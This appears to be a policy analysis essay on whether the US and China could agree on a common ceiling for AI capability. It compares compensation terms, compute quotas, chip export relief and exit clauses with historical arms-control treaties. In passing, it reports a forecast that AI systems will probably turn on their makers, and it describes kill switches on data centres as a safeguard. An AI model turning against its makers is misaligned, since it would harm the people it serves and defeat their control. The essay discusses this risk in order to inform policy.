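Trump has been more consistent. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit Xi was chairing in Shenzhen, he told leaders that America would oppose "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Repeating this in front of Xi, during a visit both men wanted to go well, suggests it is more than a bargaining position. But Trump has promised voters that America will win, so he also has political reasons to reject a tie, even if he thinks it would do the country little harm.

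The chip rule is better evidence than the speeches because it risked spoiling the summit. Trump had reportedly delayed even tougher limits, and told journalists that he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there". His administration evidently cares about restricting Chinese access to compute, but that doesn't show how much it thinks the United States would lose if both countries stopped at the same level of AI capability.

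After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is a good argument against the United States slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a common ceiling, which would limit Chinese models too.

### Whether factories make Beijing more willing

The Chinese officials, newspapers and experts quoted in September said that Chinese models were catching up, that American companies were afraid of the competition, and that a slowdown would hold China back. They seem to want China to keep advancing at the frontier. None of them argued that China's manufacturing strength would give it an advantage under a ceiling. If Beijing expected such an advantage, we might expect Chinese officials to welcome a ceiling, or at least to discuss one.

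In *The Race to What?*, the American commentator Bauschard (2026) asks why Amodei treats model capability as decisive while manufacturing, energy and deployment "fade into the background". This is a reason to doubt the value of the American lead, but Bauschard doesn't claim it would make Beijing accept a cap.

China's public proposals fit a strategy of spreading AI widely. In July Xi promoted open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai and offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities. He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These plans could continue under a ceiling, but they don't depend on one.

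Beijing's silence about manufacturing is weak evidence of whether it thinks a ceiling would suit China, because saying so would give Washington a reason to refuse one. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because China is building its own chip industry. These purchases don't settle the question either, since China would need chips to run AI in its factories under a ceiling and to build stronger AI without one.

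The idea that manufacturing makes Beijing more willing to accept a ceiling is therefore an inference by outsiders from China's economic interests. A Chinese proposal for a common limit, or an offer to admit inspectors, would be much stronger evidence. Neither was reported from the three summits.

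## Terms that could even out the losses

A government that would lose from a ceiling might still sign if the other side compensated it. In the earlier example of relative gains, Washington refused a ceiling worth 10 to the United States and 18 to China because it gave the gap between the two gains a weight of 2. If China handed over 3 of its gain, the gains would be 13 and 15, and Washington would value the deal at 13 − 2 × 2 = 9 instead of −6. China would value it at 19 instead of 34, which is much better than no deal. Each unit China gives up adds 5 to Washington's valuation, because it raises the American gain by one and shrinks the gap by two.

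Governments can't transfer gains directly, so negotiators would have to offer compensation in forms like chips, research and money. The United States has the stronger claim to compensation under a common ceiling, because it loses its lead, while China has the stronger claim under a freeze, because it stays in second place.

### Unequal limits

A treaty could cap Chinese models slightly below American ones, which would let American companies keep some of their frontier income, but China would have to accept a lower rank. A small gap would be hard to enforce, since tests of the same DeepSeek model in 2026 placed it from two to eight months behind American models.

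The best-known unequal limit is in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain and Japan fixed their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because he thought Japan would do worse in a building race against American industry. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications to most of their possessions in the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan.

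Many Japanese officers thought the ratio was dangerous and insulting. They gained influence over the next decade, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty. Even so, Finke considers the treaty relatively successful, and it did restrain battleship building until the end of 1936. That much resentment would probably end a ceiling that might have to last for decades, like MIRI's, though one meant to last five or ten years could survive it.

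Unequal limits can provoke opposition at home even when the overall bargain is fair, as happened in the United States over SALT I, the 1972 agreement on nuclear missiles. The United States accepted a limit of 1,054 land-based missiles, while the Soviet Union could keep about 1,600. American negotiators thought this was reasonable because their country had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Senator Henry Jackson objected, and Congress passed his amendment asking that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits. In 1974 the two governments agreed on an equal limit of 2,400 missiles and bombers each.

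Jackson could quote two numbers, while his opponents had to explain bombers and warheads. A deal that gave China equal models and the United States more compute could be hard to defend in both countries for the same reason. American critics would point to the equal models, and Chinese critics would point to the unequal compute.

### Compute quotas

Allowing the United States more compute would be a good way to compensate it under a common ceiling. Once both countries have equally capable models, the amount of AI work each can do depends mostly on how many copies it can run. Under a hypothetical quota of four American chips for every Chinese one, the United States could run four times as many copies.

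Whether China would gain or lose from a quota that allowed the United States four times as much compute depends on what would happen without it. By most estimates the United States now has at least eight times as much compute as China, so the quota would be a concession to China. But if Beijing expects its own chip industry to bring the two countries level in ten years, it would see the same quota as a large sacrifice.

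A commentary from LawAI, a research group working on AI and law, suggests a much more equal split. The two governments would fund a joint laboratory to train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. They would divide the compute for running these models roughly equally. The United States would give up its lead in models and most of its hardware advantage, and would seem to get only safety in return.

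Quotas also require each government to find its chips. Plan A estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the United States had nine times as many chips as China and each country hid the remaining 1.5 per cent of its own, the secret American stock would be nine times the Chinese one. But Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese government may not know where the chips smuggled into China are, in which case it couldn't prove that it was complying even if it wanted to.

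### Relief from chip export controls

The United States could offer to let China buy more American chips. It would give up a way of slowing China down, but Nvidia's extra sales would offset part of that loss. China could run more AI in its factories and offices, although its own chipmakers would face more competition. This offer suits a freeze better than a common ceiling, because under a common ceiling the United States would be compensating China even though China already gains more.

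The main danger is that Washington can't take the chips back. If China left the agreement after two years, it could race using every chip it had bought. The United States could reduce this risk by selling chips in small batches as inspectors confirmed Chinese compliance, or by selling only to monitored data centres. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman includes conditional relief among the narrow, reversible steps he prefers to a grand bargain.

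So far Washington has been reluctant to trade away the export controls. *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025) reports that Trump and Xi left the controls out of their October 2025 trade truce. A year later the Commerce Department tightened them just before the Shenzhen summit. Anthropic wants the United States to avoid making it easier for China to catch up, which is a direct argument against relaxing the controls. Kokotajlo leans towards either repealing them or enforcing them properly, because smuggling makes it harder to verify a deal.

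Relief from US chip export controls may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume, since Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are already allowed to buy.

### Shared models, research and profits

The United States could offer China the use of American models. If the models stayed in American data centres, Washington could end the arrangement at any time, so it would lose little by offering it. For the same reason, a Chinese manufacturer would be unwise to depend on this access. Published research is much more valuable to China because nobody can withdraw it, but the United States would therefore bear the full loss even if the deal soon collapsed.

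Under a freeze, American companies could share with China some of the extra profit they earned from having better models. Under a common ceiling, Chinese companies could pay licence fees for the American research that helped them catch up. At first, these fees could not make up for a loss of $20 billion a year in American frontier income, the invented figure used earlier, because the six leading Chinese developers have a combined revenue of only about $11 billion. China might find it easier to compensate the United States by guaranteeing supplies of minerals and robot parts, which China has in abundance and the United States lacks.

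The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful example of countries paying others to accept limits. China and India stayed out at first because they objected to giving up cheap refrigerants to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, financed by the richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both had done by 1992. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply.

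The ozone fund could base its payments on the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, which an engineer can calculate, but there is no way to calculate the value of an AI system that a treaty prevents. Compensation for an AI ceiling would also be far larger, and it could strengthen a military rival, which the countries paying into the ozone fund didn't fear. Few members of Congress would vote to compensate China for staying behind in AI.

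### Staged entry and exit clauses

A country that is behind may refuse to stop at the same time as the leader. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The rule was the same for everyone who signed, but these three had already carried out hundreds of tests and could continue underground. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve a nuclear monopoly. It exploded its first bomb in 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

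A freeze on AI could look much the same to Beijing. The test ban was useful even without China because it ended most atmospheric testing, but an AI ceiling would be much less useful if China stayed out, since one developer above the limit could create the danger everyone else agreed to avoid.

Staged entry would let China keep advancing for a while after the United States stopped. The United States would give up its lead and risk China not stopping when its turn came. Negotiators could divide the process into smaller exchanges. For example, the United States might pause its largest training runs for six months once China had declared its chips, then extend the pause once inspectors had checked them. Scher and colleagues also plan to introduce their halt in stages. But AI could become more dangerous during the early steps.

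Exit clauses protect a government that fears it has misjudged the deal. Finke suggests a five-year agreement that members could extend by two years, or leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the members would have time to respond.

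The right to leave is worth most to the country that would do best in a renewed race. At first this would probably be the United States, because it has more compute, so an exit clause could be part of its compensation. But the clause would give China less assurance that the limits would last. Governments can also interpret the "extraordinary" events that justify withdrawal very broadly. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

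### How Plan A divides the gains

Plan A combines several of these terms. Its open research and slower pace would let Chinese developers catch up, which Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours as "a serious concession to China". In return, the United States would lock in some of its advantage in compute. Developers would publish their methods but not their models' parameters, so they would still have something to sell. Kokotajlo has no fixed view of the right balance and expects negotiators to adjust it.

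The plan also includes safeguards in case the deal fails. After a few years the world might have 10 or 100 times as much compute, which would make a new race faster. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that tenfold compute might make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundredfold might make it ten times as fast. New data centres would therefore have kill switches that either country could use. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them, though the owners would presumably destroy the chips first.

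Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the danger of the extra compute depends on what would have happened without the plan. For someone who is 99 per cent sure that a race would kill everyone, a faster race after a failed deal adds little risk. But if the risk was only 10 per cent because a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the extra compute could make matters much worse.

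If the agreement collapsed and the kill switches worked, the United States would return to roughly the compute advantage it had at the start, but China would have read several years of published American research and would leave in a stronger position than it entered. According to Friedman, the plan itself puts the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent.

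The losses from destruction could also be unequal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, suggests that China might rely less on AI chips and so gain an advantage by triggering the destruction. Suppose each economy produces 100, with the new data centres accounting for 40 of American output and 25 of Chinese output (invented figures). Destroying them would leave the United States with 60 and China with 75. Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres could tempt either side to strike first during a false alarm.

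Another objection in the same critique is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after training in 2031. American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries, so the Chinese company loses its discovery. Later bans would create new losers, so the governments could not settle all the compensation in advance. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that even loosely structured bargaining with open research would improve on the present race.

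### Terms that one side would refuse

Friedman's main objection is that the terms most likely to attract China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones American politicians would be least willing to give. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Better inspections can't solve this problem, because they help each government check whether its rival is keeping the agreement but don't give either one a reason to want it.

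He also thinks countries other than the United States and China would need concessions. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all supply parts of the chip industry and could demand a share of the benefits. Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under international inspection.

Kokotajlo answers objections like this by arguing that the leader has its own reasons to want a deal. A country's nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks AI systems will more likely than not turn on their makers under current conditions. Americans also have reason to fear that a president or a company in control of superintelligence could end democracy in the United States. If Washington believed in either risk, it would see less value in the lead it was giving up. Even so, he told 80,000 Hours that the United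 States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well.

Friedman is right if the two countries are only dividing a fixed amount of power, since any Chinese gain is then an American loss. But if a ceiling also prevents a catastrophe, both countries can benefit, and terms between his two extremes might satisfy both governments. In the earlier extension of Gan's model, a 55 per cent American share of control worked better than 50 or 65 when both governments put the risk of a race at 40 per cent.

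### Inspections that fall mainly on the United States

An agreement could also put most of the burden on the leader. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work. In this scenario, the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and nobody steals the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to build superintelligence and threatens war if they continue.

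In a story that Scher and Thiergart present as plausible rather than as a forecast, the United States agrees to slow down in order to avoid a war, and lets China check that it is doing so. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because China has so few chips. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the income from American growth.

The United States would bear almost all the burden, so it would sign only if it believed the threat. It would also worry that giving in would encourage China to make more threats. Older American models would be worth little to China at present. If American companies release a new generation about every six months, the previous one would be roughly as good as what Chinese developers already have. In the story, the American lead is presumably much longer. A share of American growth from AI would be worth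 more to China. If AI added $1 trillion a year to the American economy, a 5 per cent share would bring China $50 billion.

### Which beliefs make a deal possible

Compensation can leave both countries better off only if one gains more from the ceiling than the other loses. The table below uses the earlier invented figures for a ceiling at top-expert level, in the case where China is better at adopting AI and the risk of catastrophe under the ceiling is 5 per cent. A payment is assumed to be worth as much to the country that receives it as it costs the country that makes it.

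| Risk without a ceiling, according to Washington | According to Beijing | US change | China's change | Payment that would help both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | −29 | −6 | None |
| 40% | 40% | −13 | +8 | None |
| 50% | 50% | −5 | +15 | China pays 5 to 15 |
| 40% | 60% | −13 | +22 | China pays 13 to 22 |
| 70% | 20% | +11 | −6 | United States pays 6 to 11 |

If the two governments agree about the risk, the United States would accept the ceiling at a risk of about 43 per cent with compensation from China, compared with about 56 per cent without it. If only Washington is very worried, the United States would compensate China instead, and could sensibly offer relief from chip controls.

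Both countries could still benefit if China compensated the United States with something worth more to the United States than to China. At a risk of 40 per cent, the United States needs 13 to break even, and China can give up only 8 before it loses overall. But if a guaranteed supply of minerals meant a loss of 6 for China and a gain of 14 for the United States, the United States would come out ahead by 1 and China by 2.

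If each country valued a catastrophe at −200 instead of zero, the thresholds would fall from 56 and 43 per cent to about 20 and 15 per cent. Persuading both governments that a catastrophe would be terrible could therefore achieve more than improving the terms.

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side. As long as they think this way, they have little reason to accept a deal, let alone give anything up for one. He thinks they might change their minds if they concluded that American compute would keep them behind. The critique of Plan A expresses more doubt that they will, because China already leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and may expect to win anyway. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.
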